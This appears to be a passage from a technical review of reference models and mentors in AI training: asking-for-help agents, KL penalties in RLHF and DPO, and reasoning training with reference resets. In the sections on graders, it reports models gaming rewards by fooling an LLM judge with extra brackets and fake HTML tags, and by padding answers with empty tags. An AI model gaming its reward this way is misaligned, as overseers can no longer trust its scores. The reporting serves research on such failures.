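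A small simulation used a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three demanding clients. For each client, the mentor chose four features at random, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star, each with a probability of one third, two thirds or 1. That allows 531,441 possible models of the mentor. Clients left if the pattern of recommendations became clearly wrong. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run and no client left. Clients wanted a recommendation in about three steps out of eight, so the imitator asked for help in about 4 percent of those steps.

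A computer can check half a million models, but there are about 10^30 possible strings of 100 bits, and a useful model of a person would need far more than 100 bits. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that nobody knew how to approximate the method efficiently. Training several neural networks and using the lowest probability any of them assigns might be a start, but the guarantee fails if none of the networks resembles the mentor in the situation that matters. They were reluctant to recommend this approach where an error could be catastrophic.

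Even a perfect version of the reference policy might assign very little probability to every action. No policy would then be close to it, and the agent would have to stop or ask. A reference tied to human behavior could also limit what a system achieves.

### Pessimism about events that have never happened

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies the same caution to an agent that pursues reward itself. The agent collects the most likely models of the world, in order, until together they hold more than a share β of the total weight. It then looks for the policy with the best worst-case result across these models. It asks the mentor when a randomly drawn model of the mentor predicts enough extra reward, or when every policy's worst case is zero.

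They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event for the first time, even if its designers did not think to prohibit that event. The proof uses a switching program like the one in the theorem about KL penalties, but with the opposite effect. For any event that has not yet happened, some model matches the true world exactly until the event and predicts zero reward from then on. This model is consistent with the records. If β is high enough for the agent to keep it, the worst-case reward for causing the event is zero, so the agent chooses something else or asks.

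The probability of failure is at most (1 − β) divided by the starting weight of that model. If the weight is one in a million, β must be at least 0.99999999 to keep the risk to 1 percent. The proof also assumes that the agent considers every world model up to some level of complexity, which makes the full method intractable.

The rule does not distinguish between harmful and beneficial events. A medical system that followed it would avoid being the first to cause a new kind of disaster, but it would also have to wait for the mentor to try any new cure first. If the mentor once caused a disaster, this guarantee would no longer stop the agent from causing it again.

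Unlike a pure imitator, this agent can do better than its mentor at things that have already happened. Cohen and Hutter give an example in which the mentor flips a fair coin. Heads earns 1 and tails earns 0.5, so the agent learns to choose heads more often. They prove that in the long run the agent performs at least as well as the mentor and its probability of asking approaches zero, but they give no limit on how long this takes.

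### How often an agent must ask

Conservative UCB's budget for trials doesn't help when a mistake is irreversible. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) treat the payoff at each step as the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The agent tries to keep the product of these chances close to what a mentor would achieve. It never sees the payoffs and learns only from what the mentor does when asked.

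They first prove that, without further assumptions, any agent whose rate of asking the mentor for help falls to zero will almost certainly cause a catastrophe in the worst case. For example, suppose situations lie along a line divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one action carries no risk and the other carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe each time it is taken. The mentor knows which action is safe, but asking in one section reveals nothing about the others. Over a million steps, an agent that learns the answer in 1,000 sections and guesses in the rest has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe, while the mentor would certainly avoid it.

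Their positive result therefore needs two assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. There must also be *local generalization*, meaning that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe as the mentor's own choice in a similar one:

difference in safety ≤ L × distance between the situations,

where L is a constant. For example, an action that is safe for a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be almost as safe for a 3.1 mm spot, if nothing else differs. The agent predicts the mentor's action and takes it if the mentor has already chosen that action in a similar enough situation. Otherwise it asks. The learning keeps mistakes rare, and the similarity test keeps each one from being very dangerous.

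*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that also need to earn reward. The paper compares the agent's reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. Otherwise, an agent that fell into a permanent trap could count as successful for earning as much as the trap allowed. The paper proves that the agent's average shortfall relative to the mentor and its rate of asking for help both approach zero.

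The rates depend on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. In the 2024 paper, the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), and in the 2025 paper as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The table shows the number of questions these rates imply as a share of a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions | 2024 rate | 2025 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |
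| 100 | 97% | 93% |

With 10 dimensions, the newer rate takes about 10^22 steps to fall to 10 percent. Plaut and colleagues call the rate "only barely sublinear" when the number of dimensions is large and say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They expect that starting with recorded decisions would help, since the mentor would not have to cover every kind of situation from scratch.

The agent must also measure similarity perfectly, but reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is still an unsolved problem. If it mistakes a new situation for a familiar one, it doesn't ask for help, and the guarantee no longer holds. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, tests whether asking for help can benefit agents that pursue the wrong goal in new situations. The answer was "mostly yes," but the methods had substantial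 weaknesses.

If no mentor is available, an agent might stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), which Plaut co-wrote, reports that selectively quitting makes language-model agents safer.

### The mentor's own limits

A live mentor can examine a new situation, look things up and change their mind, while a frozen reference model can only extrapolate from old text. A doctor who sees an unusual reaction to a drug, for example, can order another test before deciding. A mentor is therefore a better source of caution than a reference model in exactly the situations that Cohen and colleagues' theorem relies on.

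But deferring to the mentor can also preserve the mentor's mistakes. Plaut and colleagues allow the mentor to be wrong and guarantee only that the agent will do nearly as well. If the doctor always overlooks a better drug, the agent can overlook it forever and still meet the guarantee. For high-stakes uses, the 2024 paper recommends a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggests that it may be better to avoid an application if no such person exists.

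In all these methods, the mentor responds to a request by choosing an action, rather than by approving one that the agent proposes. This matters because, as Cohen and Hutter warn, people may not recognize that an unfamiliar plan leads to disaster, even if they would never have come up with it themselves. A doctor might never prescribe a dangerous combination of 12 drugs but might still approve it if a system presented it persuasively.

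Some variety in the mentor's behavior can reduce lock-in, as it would have in Dane County. Plaut and colleagues describe a result by Kosoy (2019) for problems with a limited number of situations. If the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one, the agent can eventually do as well as the best policy, even though the mentor doesn't.

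## Preference training and the reference model's own errors

An agent that defers to a mentor can keep the mentor's mistakes. In preference training, developers expect human judgments to correct the mistakes of the reference model. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, showed that a KL penalty keeps part of the reference model's bias even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

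### How 60 percent becomes 27 percent

Suppose people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 by 60 to 40, but the reference model gives answer 1 only 20 percent of the time. Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry rule:

P(answer 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / ( exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) ).

A 60–40 preference therefore makes exp(r₁) 1.5 times as large as exp(r₂). With β at 1, the closed-form solution for a KL penalty multiplies the reference's odds by the same 1.5, so the trained model gives answer 1 with probability

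(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 0.27.

The model still gives the less popular answer most of the time, and collecting more comparisons would not change that.

Lowering β weakens the reference model's influence, but it also exaggerates the preference. The table shows how often the trained model gives answer 1.

| β | Reference gives it 20% | Reference gives it 50% | Reference gives it 80% |
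|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 60% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 69% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 98% | 99.6% |

No single β produces 60 percent in every column. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, note that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, if people prefer one answer to another 80–20 and the reference model is evenly split between them, the trained model gives the preferred answer 99.9999 percent of the time.

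Other measures of distance have the same problem. KL divergence is one of the *f-divergences*, which average some function of the ratio between the new and old probabilities. Xiao and colleagues show that with any f-divergence, the trained model's odds are still the reference's odds multiplied by a factor that depends on the rewards. The other f-divergences are worse than KL in one respect, because they distort preferences even when β is 1 and the reference is evenly split.

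### Preference collapse

If the reference gives answer 1 once in 1,000 times, the trained model with β at 1 gives it about 1.5 times in 1,000, even though most people prefer it. Xiao and colleagues use the term *preference collapse* for the extreme case, where an answer's probability stays at zero because the reference never gives it.

In pairs of answers sampled from two language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, one answer was often far more probable than the other, while the reward models' preferences were much more even.

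Xiao and colleagues suspect that length is partly responsible. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so ten extra tokens with a probability of one half each make an answer about 1,000 times less likely. Longer answers also let a model express the same opinion in a huge number of ways, so the probabilities of two particular texts may reveal little about how often it takes each side. The calculation applies more directly to short answers, such as "tea" or "coffee."

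Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, use the term "preference collapse" for training without a KL penalty, where the best policy always gives the highest-scoring answer. A 51–49 preference would then become 100–0, whatever the reference model did. This differs from the collapse that Xiao and colleagues describe, which the penalty itself causes.

### Matching people's preferences

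To find a penalty that would produce exactly 60 percent, Xiao and colleagues derived a differential equation that any such penalty must satisfy. Apart from terms that do not affect the result, the only solution is to maximize

average reward − average of ln new(y),

where y is an answer. The second part, including its minus sign, is the policy's *entropy*, which is higher when the policy spreads its probability over more answers. The best policy is then exp(r(y)) divided by the sum of such terms over all answers, which matches the Bradley–Terry preferences. The reference model does not appear in the formula.

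Without the reference, however, OPT-1.3B stopped writing natural text. The *perplexity* of its output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 under a KL penalty. Nearly all possible strings of tokens are nonsense, and a reward model may score nonsense unreliably.

Xiao and colleagues therefore brought the reference model back as a filter. Their conditional version rewards entropy where the reference model's probability is above a threshold and applies a KL penalty elsewhere. They measured the mismatch between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's as a KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. The table shows the settings behind their main results.

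| Model and method | Mismatch | Perplexity | Average length | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, KL penalty | 2.23 | 4.82 | 108 | 1.05 |
| Llama-2-7B, conditional matching | 1.57 | 5.64 | 254 | 0.79 |
| OPT-1.3B, KL penalty | 1.16 | 6.81 | 110 | 1.85 |
| OPT-1.3B, conditional matching | 0.68 | 7.08 | 229 | 1.71 |

The mismatch fell by about 30 percent for Llama and 41 percent for OPT. Across all six combinations of model and β, the best threshold reduced it by 13 to 41 percent. These reductions support the method's main claim, but the trained models remained far from a perfect match. The answers also became more than twice as long, and entropy fell, although the new penalty was supposed to encourage variety.

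Slocum and colleagues keep the reference but separate two effects of the KL penalty. One part of the penalty pulls the model toward text that the reference finds likely, and the other encourages variety. Giving the first part weight b and the second weight a leads to

new(y) ∝ ref(y)^(b/a) × p(y)^(1/a),

where p(y) is the share of people who prefer y. An ordinary KL penalty sets a and b to the same value. In the example, setting a to 1 and b to 0.1 gives answer 1 a probability of 57 percent, close to the 60 percent who prefer it.

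Matching the population is not always desirable. Xiao and colleagues intend it only for questions of opinion or taste, since a model should not give a wrong answer 40 percent of the time because 40 percent of people chose it. Slocum and colleagues found that quality declined when *a* was high enough to match preferences fully, and that an intermediate value worked best. They suggest that noisy labels may be one reason. Raters disagreed about 37 percent of the comparisons in their dataset, and much of that may be random error, which exaggerating the majority's preference would reduce in the same way that taking a vote does.

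### Direct preference optimization

Many developers skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons. The best-known method, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), starts from the closed-form solution and solves it for the reward:

r(y) = β × ln( new(y)/ref(y) ) + β × ln Z.

The Bradley–Terry rule uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term with Z cancels. If w is the answer that people preferred and l is the other one, DPO minimizes the loss

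−ln σ( β × [ ln( new(w)/new(l) ) − ln( ref(w)/ref(l) ) ] ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The loss falls as the model raises the odds of the preferred answer relative to the reference's odds. The formula has no explicit KL penalty, but the reference still acts as an anchor because DPO measures progress from it.

As a result, the loss can fall a long way while the model still gives the worse answer a higher probability. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, worked out how far it must fall before the model ranks the better answer (w) above the worse one (l). Here c is how much the reference model favors the worse answer, in nats, or c = ln( ref(l)/ref(w) ).

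1. At the start, the new model equals the reference. The two logarithms cancel and the loss is −ln σ(0) = ln 2, or about 0.693.
2. The ranking reverses when new(w) = new(l), which makes the first logarithm zero.
3. The loss at that point is −ln σ(βc), or ln(1 + e^(−βc)).

When β is 0.1 and the advantage is 20 nats, the loss must fall from 0.693 to ln(1 + e^−2), or about 0.127. The table's first results column shows this threshold for other advantages.

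| Reference's advantage for the worse answer | Loss at which the ranking reverses | Share of people who must prefer the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 nats | 0.474 | 62% |
| 20 nats | 0.127 | 88% |
| 50 nats | 0.007 | 99.3% |

The last column follows from another of their results, which gives the outcome of perfect training on the true shares of people who prefer each answer. If 80 percent of people prefer the better answer but the reference model gives the worse one a log-probability 20 nats higher, the trained model still ranks the worse answer first. Small differences per token can add up to a gap this large, since 0.2 nats per token comes to 20 nats over 100 tokens.

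DPO's updates also shrink before the ranking reverses. The size of each update is proportional to σ(−z), where z is the quantity inside σ in the loss. In the 20-nat example, this factor falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.12 when the two answers become equally likely.

### How often training corrected the rankings

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on human comparisons from Anthropic. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, when the loss on held-out data reached its minimum, the model correctly ranked fewer than 10 percent of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. Training mostly widened the margin on pairs that were already ranked correctly. Rankings improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

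They also tested four released models, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, on the AlpacaFarm comparisons. The models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in only 40 to 42 percent of pairs, or 53 to 54 percent after adjusting for length. On most of the other common datasets, such models also scored below 60 percent.

Chen and colleagues calculated that, for typical values of β and without the length adjustment, perfect training would rank between 93 and 99 percent of the AlpacaFarm pairs correctly, many more than the trained models did. Most of the errors therefore came from training that ended far from its best solution, and far fewer came from bias in that solution. Some of the gap may also reflect differences between these comparisons and the ones the models had trained on.

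### When the reference model counts as evidence

The 27 percent figure may be correct. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference as a prior belief and the reward as new evidence. In the two-answer example, the prior odds of answer 1 are 1 to 4 and the evidence favors it by 3 to 2. Multiplying these by Bayes' rule gives odds of 3 to 8, or 27 percent. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same equivalence for whole sequences of an agent's steps.

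Whether this result is right depends on why the reference gives answer 1 only 20 percent of the time, which the formula does not take into account. If the reference learned from thousands of medical texts that answer 1 is usually wrong, a 60–40 vote among annotators should not overturn that. If it gives answer 1 a low probability only because the answer is long, or because a popular myth contradicts it, that probability should carry much less weight.

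Bayes' rule also requires the prior and the evidence to be separate sources of information. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites research in which annotators tended to choose text to which base models assigned high probability, even when both answers were equally correct. If the reference model favors the same text, this bias is counted twice, once through the annotators' choices and again through the KL penalty. Removing the penalty would still leave the annotators' bias.

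The choice of β is also hard to justify on Bayesian grounds. With β at 0.1, the evidence counts ten times, as if ten independent groups had each split 60 to 40. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian view offers little guidance on such settings.

Their strongest argument for the anchor is that a model without one should eventually produce only its highest-scoring text, even with a perfect reward. Researchers have seen models become repetitive in translation, summarization and other tasks. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) finds a similar collapse in a simplified choice problem, where a KL penalty prevents it. But the protection is partial. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also cites evidence that a KL penalty alone does not preserve the reference's variety, which fits the calculations for small β.

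Korbak and colleagues recommend separating the choice of a target policy from the problem of reaching it. Xiao and colleagues object to the target itself, so better optimization would not resolve their objection. Released models have low ranking accuracy mainly because they fail to reach the target.

### Ranking answers and writing them

A wrong ranking may have little effect on what a model writes, because both answers in a stored pair may be so improbable that the model would almost never produce either. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, and note that a model could rank answers well and still write poor ones.

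They tested the connection by having GPT-4 judge 500 of the Pythia model's answers at different stages of DPO training. At first, ranking accuracy rose with the *win rate*, the share of answers the judge preferred to a competitor's. As the model's weights moved further from the reference, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. They saw the same pattern when they varied the reference's influence in the loss. They suspect that training too hard on the comparisons damages writing ability the model acquired before preference training.

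The reference model can preserve both wrong rankings and good writing, so developers who remove it need another way to protect the writing.

### Training without the reference, or with only part of it

*Simple preference optimization* (SimPO) removes the reference model from the loss, which saves memory. It compares the two answers by their average log-probability per token, so it doesn't penalize an answer for being long, and it requires the preferred answer to lead by a set margin. It continues to train on a pair until the model itself ranks the answers correctly. Raheja and Pochhi recommend SimPO as the default for most developers with moderate computing resources.

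Results from controlled tests are more mixed. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes on grade-school math problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, the model trained with SimPO solved 39 percent of the test problems and the one trained with DPO solved 49 percent. SimPO also trailed DPO at 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, and at 3 billion it did worse than the untrained model. At 7 billion, SimPO scored 86 percent and DPO 84 percent. Part of SimPO's advantage at that size came from putting answers in the required format.

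Li also compared DPO with 19 variants at 1.5 billion parameters, using five runs of each, and none was significantly better after correction for multiple comparisons. Removing the reference had no consistent effect, since ORPO, which had the highest average, and the two methods with the lowest averages all work without one. SimPO's poor results on small models may also reflect its settings, because Li used a β of 0.1, while Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, tried values of 2 and 10 for methods that average over length.

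A better reference helps but does not solve the problem. On a large set of comparisons, even a reference already trained with SimPO gave the worse answer a higher probability in about 45 percent of pairs. Yuan and colleagues proposed HyPO, a compromise between DPO and SimPO that uses the reference when it ranks a pair correctly and otherwise treats it as neutral. In the 20-nat example, the update factor under HyPO starts at 0.88. When the two answers become equally likely, it is still 0.5, compared with 0.12 under DPO.

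The table shows how often a GPT-4 judge preferred each model's answers to GPT-4's on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, after correcting for length. TR-DPO is a version of DPO that updates the reference model during training.

| Method | Mistral 7B, base | Mistral 7B, instruct | Llama 3 8B, base | Llama 3 8B, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.6% | 35.1% | 24.3% | 40.9% |
| SimPO | 27.3% | 38.4% | 30.7% | 46.0% |
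| TR-DPO | 24.9% | 36.5% | 31.8% | 46.7% |
| HyPO | 32.8% | 38.9% | 34.7% | 49.5% |

Every alternative beat DPO here. SimPO, which removes the reference, did better than TR-DPO, which updates it, on Mistral and slightly worse on Llama, so neither approach was clearly better. HyPO had the best results, but it also used a stronger reference and an extra margin. Without them, it still beat DPO by an average of about 4.7 percentage points on the Llama models, roughly half its advantage with them.

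HyPO ignores the reference model exactly when it ranks the answers differently from the human label, which is a mistake if the label is wrong. Suppose an annotator prefers a fluent answer with a false date, and the reference model gives the accurate answer a much higher probability. DPO's updates would shrink as the false answer became more likely, possibly before it overtook the accurate one. HyPO would keep pushing the model toward the false answer until it ranked first. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge their method may amplify such errors more than DPO does.

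## Reasoning training: dropping the anchor or moving it

In mathematics and programming, developers often don't need human labels, because a program can compare a model's final answer with the known one or run its code on tests. Developers call training a model on these checks *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model writes a long chain of reasoning, and the program typically gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

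Such a check is much harder to fool than a learned reward model, so there is less need to keep the model near text on which the reward is reliable. The penalty for moving away from the reference also adds up over long reasoning. Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and moves an average of 0.1 nats per token away from the reference. The total is 1,000 nats, so even with β at 0.001, the penalty equals the full reward for a correct answer.

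### Removing the penalty

*DAPO* (2025), an open training system for reasoning models from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, dropped the KL term. The team explained that training from human feedback aims to adjust a model without moving it far from where it started. A model that learns long reasoning can move far from its starting point, so they considered the restriction unnecessary. They rewarded only the final answer, and converted the answers to their 17,000 training problems into integers so that a program could check them with few errors.

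Their 32-billion-parameter model rose from nearly 0 to 50 percent on AIME 2024, a difficult high school mathematics competition. DeepSeek had reached 47 percent from the same base model with twice as many training steps. The team's breakdown attributes the improvement from 30 to 50 percent to five other changes, so the result doesn't show that removing the penalty helped.

DAPO keeps another limit on movement, called *clipping*. Once a token's probability has risen by a set fraction, training stops rewarding further increases until the next batch of samples. With the usual limit of 20 percent, a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. DAPO raises the limit to 28 percent to give rare tokens more room. Clipping compares the model only with its recent version, so it limits how much the model can change per batch but not in total. Even at 20 percent per batch,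 a token could go from 0.01 to over 0.9 in 25 batches.

Whether the penalty is worth keeping depends heavily on the grader. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares two graders on the same grade-school math problems. One applies a fixed rule to the answer and its format. The other is a small language model that sees the correct answer and scores the response from 1 to 5. The table shows how often the trained models were actually correct.

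| Training | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model | Language-model judge, 0.5B model | Language-model judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |

With the rule, the penalty made the smaller model worse and hardly affected the larger one. With the judge, the larger model ended up far worse than it started unless it had a penalty. Some models fooled the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. Checkable answers therefore weaken the case for an anchor only if the check is reliable.

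### How a tiny penalty can prevent collapse

Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that they needed a penalty even with a rule-based reward. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, they trained models to answer questions about videos of rooms, such as how far apart two objects are. Training easily collapsed with β at zero, but a β of 0.0001 prevented this. They suggest that the result may be specific to this kind of task.

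The penalty didn't stop their models from exploiting the reward. Some answers earned credit for the right format but left the observations blank. When the researchers added a reward for length, the model padded its answers with more empty tags.

A β of 0.0001 should barely matter, because under the formula for the best penalized policy it would multiply the odds of a correct answer by e^10,000. The penalty may instead matter when the reward doesn't distinguish between answers. Most of these systems use *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which samples several answers to each problem and scores each one against the group's average. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, its rewards don't change the model, and even a tiny penalty is then the only thing that does.

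This can happen when a model's answers become nearly identical, a problem called entropy collapse. In *Scaling Up RL*, a report from NVIDIA, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) found that a β of 0.0001 and DAPO's looser clipping each helped prevent it, and they used both in a run of about 16,000 GPU hours. They argue that the case for removing the penalty often concerns base models that have not yet learned from worked examples. Their model could already write coherent reasoning, so there was more to protect.

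A small penalty may only delay a decline in performance. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter math model with DAPO until just before its score on AIME 2024 began to fall. They then continued training from this best checkpoint, using it as the reference. Without a penalty, the score dropped at once, although the reward on the training problems kept rising. Penalties of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 delayed the decline. A penalty of 1 prevented it but also stopped the model from improving.

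The same standard of correctness applied in training and testing, so the model was not fooling the grader. Huang and colleagues think it settled on a few shortcuts that worked for the training problems and lost other ways of solving problems. The standard KL penalty only weakly discourages this loss. Anchoring to the original base model instead made performance deteriorate rapidly.

### Resetting the reference

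Developers can also move the anchor instead of removing it. In a *reference reset*, they replace the reference with a copy of the current model. The KL divergence falls to zero, and the model can then start moving away from the new reference.

The effect follows from the closed-form solution. If training runs until it reaches the best penalized policy, the first round gives

new₁(a) ∝ ref(a) × exp( r(a)/β ),

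where ∝ means "proportional to." The second round uses new₁ as its reference and multiplies by the same factor again:

new₂(a) ∝ new₁(a) × exp( r(a)/β ) ∝ ref(a) × exp( 2r(a)/β ).

After k rounds, the factor is exp( k × r(a)/β ), which equals exp( r(a)/(β/k) ). So k complete rounds produce the same policy as a single round with β divided by k.

In the earlier example, where the reference gives the better action a probability of 0.01, five rounds with β at 1 raise it to 0.60 and ten raise it to 0.9955, the same values a single round reached with β at 0.2 and 0.1, respectively. Each reset loosens the original limit further, even though β never changes. A round that the developers stop early loosens the limit by less.

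Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *FABSVer*, argue for resets with a theorem about a reward ceiling:

average reward ≤ KL(new ‖ ref) + ln( average of e^r under the reference ).

With a fixed reference, the last term is constant, so the ceiling stops rising when the KL divergence does. Setting β to 1 in the identity used earlier to derive the closed form gives the inequality, because KL(new ‖ target) can't be negative.

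However, the ceiling is a weak explanation for the slowdown they saw. Their reward is never above 1 and the last term is never negative, so the theorem sets no limit once the model has moved 1 nat, which is very little for a solution hundreds of tokens long. The slowdown could instead come from the penalty for moving further, which a reset also lowers.

Pan and colleagues trained models to solve math problems and judge whether their own answers were right. They made 16 passes through the data and reset the reference after every four. The table shows average scores on five benchmarks.

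| Model size | Correct answers, fixed reference | Correct answers, resets | Correct self-judgments, fixed reference | Correct self-judgments, resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 25.6% | 26.6% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| 3B | 33.3% | 33.9% | 70.8% | 77.0% |
| 7B | 42.6% | 44.1% | 71.1% | 73.7% |

Resets raised both averages at every size, but the gains in correct answers were small and the results have no error margins. The comparison also lacks a run with a smaller fixed β, which could in theory have reached the same policy.

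Liu and colleagues used resets in their much longer run. When they extended their first stage of training, scores on programming problems fell sharply. After a reset, the model kept improving under the same settings. But they also cleared the optimizer's stored state, which affects the size and direction of later updates, so it is unclear which change helped. In later stages they also changed the data, the rewards and the length limit.

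### The same destination by a different route

If resets only lowered the effective penalty, a smaller β should work just as well. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* derives the same β/k rule and tests this prediction on summaries of Reddit posts, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. A 1-billion-parameter model trained with resets won 78 percent of comparisons with reference summaries, compared with 62 percent for the best fixed β without resets. Resets also helped two of the three other models tested, but made no real difference for the third.

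This comparison tested different values of β, each held fixed during training. A penalty that declines during training would be more like resets, since both start with a tight limit and loosen it later.

The researchers attribute the advantage to the path training takes. After each reset, the reward rises quickly and the *gradient*, which gives the direction and size of the model's next update, becomes large. If training continues after the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks. In their experiment, the model also became less sensitive to small changes in its weights during this later stage, and the reward model scored its answers more accurately.

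They explain this by distinguishing sharp peaks in the reward from flat ones. At a sharp peak, a tiny change to an answer, such as a different bracket, changes its score a lot. The true quality of an answer rarely changes so abruptly, so a sharp peak is often a sign of an error in the reward. A small gradient after training suggests a flatter region, where this kind of error is less likely.

This led to the paper's main proposal, *gradient regularization*, which drops the KL penalty and instead penalizes large gradients directly. On the grade-school math problems, it reached 56.2 and 75.7 percent with the rule, and 41.0 and 67.8 percent with the judge. All four scores are higher than the corresponding results in the earlier table, both with a KL penalty and without one.

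The method also did best on general instructions, where the case for resets was weaker. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Nano preferred each model's answers to the reference answers.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

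Resets did worse than the ordinary KL penalty at two of the three sizes, so their advantage on summaries may not carry over to other tasks. The researchers acknowledge that gradient regularization could favor a region where the reward is flat but wrong, for example where a grader gives high scores to every long answer. The supporting theory also assumes continuous actions, while language models choose among separate tokens.

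### Correct solutions that the model rarely tries

A fixed anchor can keep a correct line of reasoning rare if the original model rarely used it. Suppose the original model solves a problem by a familiar method 10 percent of the time and by an unusual method once in 100,000 attempts. Both methods give the right answer and earn a reward of 1, so the formula multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. With β at 0.1, the familiar method rises to 99.95 percent and the unusual one to 0.01 percent. The familiar method stays 10,000 times as common at any β above zero.

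Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, identify this effect as a central reason why reasoning training tends to reinforce a few familiar methods. Another obstacle would remain whatever β is, even with no penalty, because training can reinforce only the answers it samples. With 16 samples per problem, the unusual method would appear in about one in 6,250 groups.

Removing the penalty gives a rough test of which obstacle matters more. Lee and colleagues did this with a 7-billion-parameter math model and measured how often it succeeded in a single attempt and in at least one of 256 attempts. If the penalty were the main obstacle to finding rare solutions, removing it should have improved success in 256 attempts. The table shows averages over three benchmarks.

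| Training | One attempt | At least one of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7% | 70.8% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 26.6% | 71.4% |
| GRPO without KL penalty | 25.8% | 70.1% |
| GRPO with penalty on KL(ref ‖ new) | 26.5% | 72.7% |
| GRPO with SAGE | 28.4% | 72.9% |

Without the penalty, the reward during training was clearly higher, but success did not improve on either measure. This suggests that the anchor was not the main obstacle. However, removing the penalty also led to overfitting, which could have hidden a benefit, and the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. A better experiment would also vary the number of samples per problem while keeping the penalty fixed.

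SAGE keeps the penalty but changes the reference. It replaces KL(new ‖ ref) with a penalty for moving away from q × ref, where q is larger at points where the model is unsure which token should come next. A solution could often take a different direction at these points. The change lowers the penalty for writing such passages, so it also affects which solutions the model samples.

On AIME problems, proof by contradiction appeared in about 3.3 percent of correct solutions with SAGE and 0.8 percent with ordinary GRPO. The researchers detected it by keyword search, so these figures are approximate. SAGE raises the probability of rare solutions but cannot create one that the reference gives zero probability. With a model already trained on long reasoning, it also didn't increase the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, compared with the same model before SAGE.

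Training on correct answers can still do more than make a model repeat the solutions it already tends to produce. Mittal and colleagues compared it with training a model to produce the outputs that were most likely under its original version. On one set of math problems, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 67 percent when rewarded for correct answers. When trained on likelihood instead, it peaked at about 64 percent and then fell to 20 percent as it shifted toward very short outputs. Rewarding correct answers helped more on harder problems.

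### Corrections instead of a fixed limit

*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) uses the original model as an editor. The editor receives the question and the trained model's answer, and is instructed to repeat a good answer exactly and make only small corrections to a bad one. The trained model then learns from the edited answer. If the answer needed no correction, this puts almost no pressure on the trained model, however far it has moved from the original.

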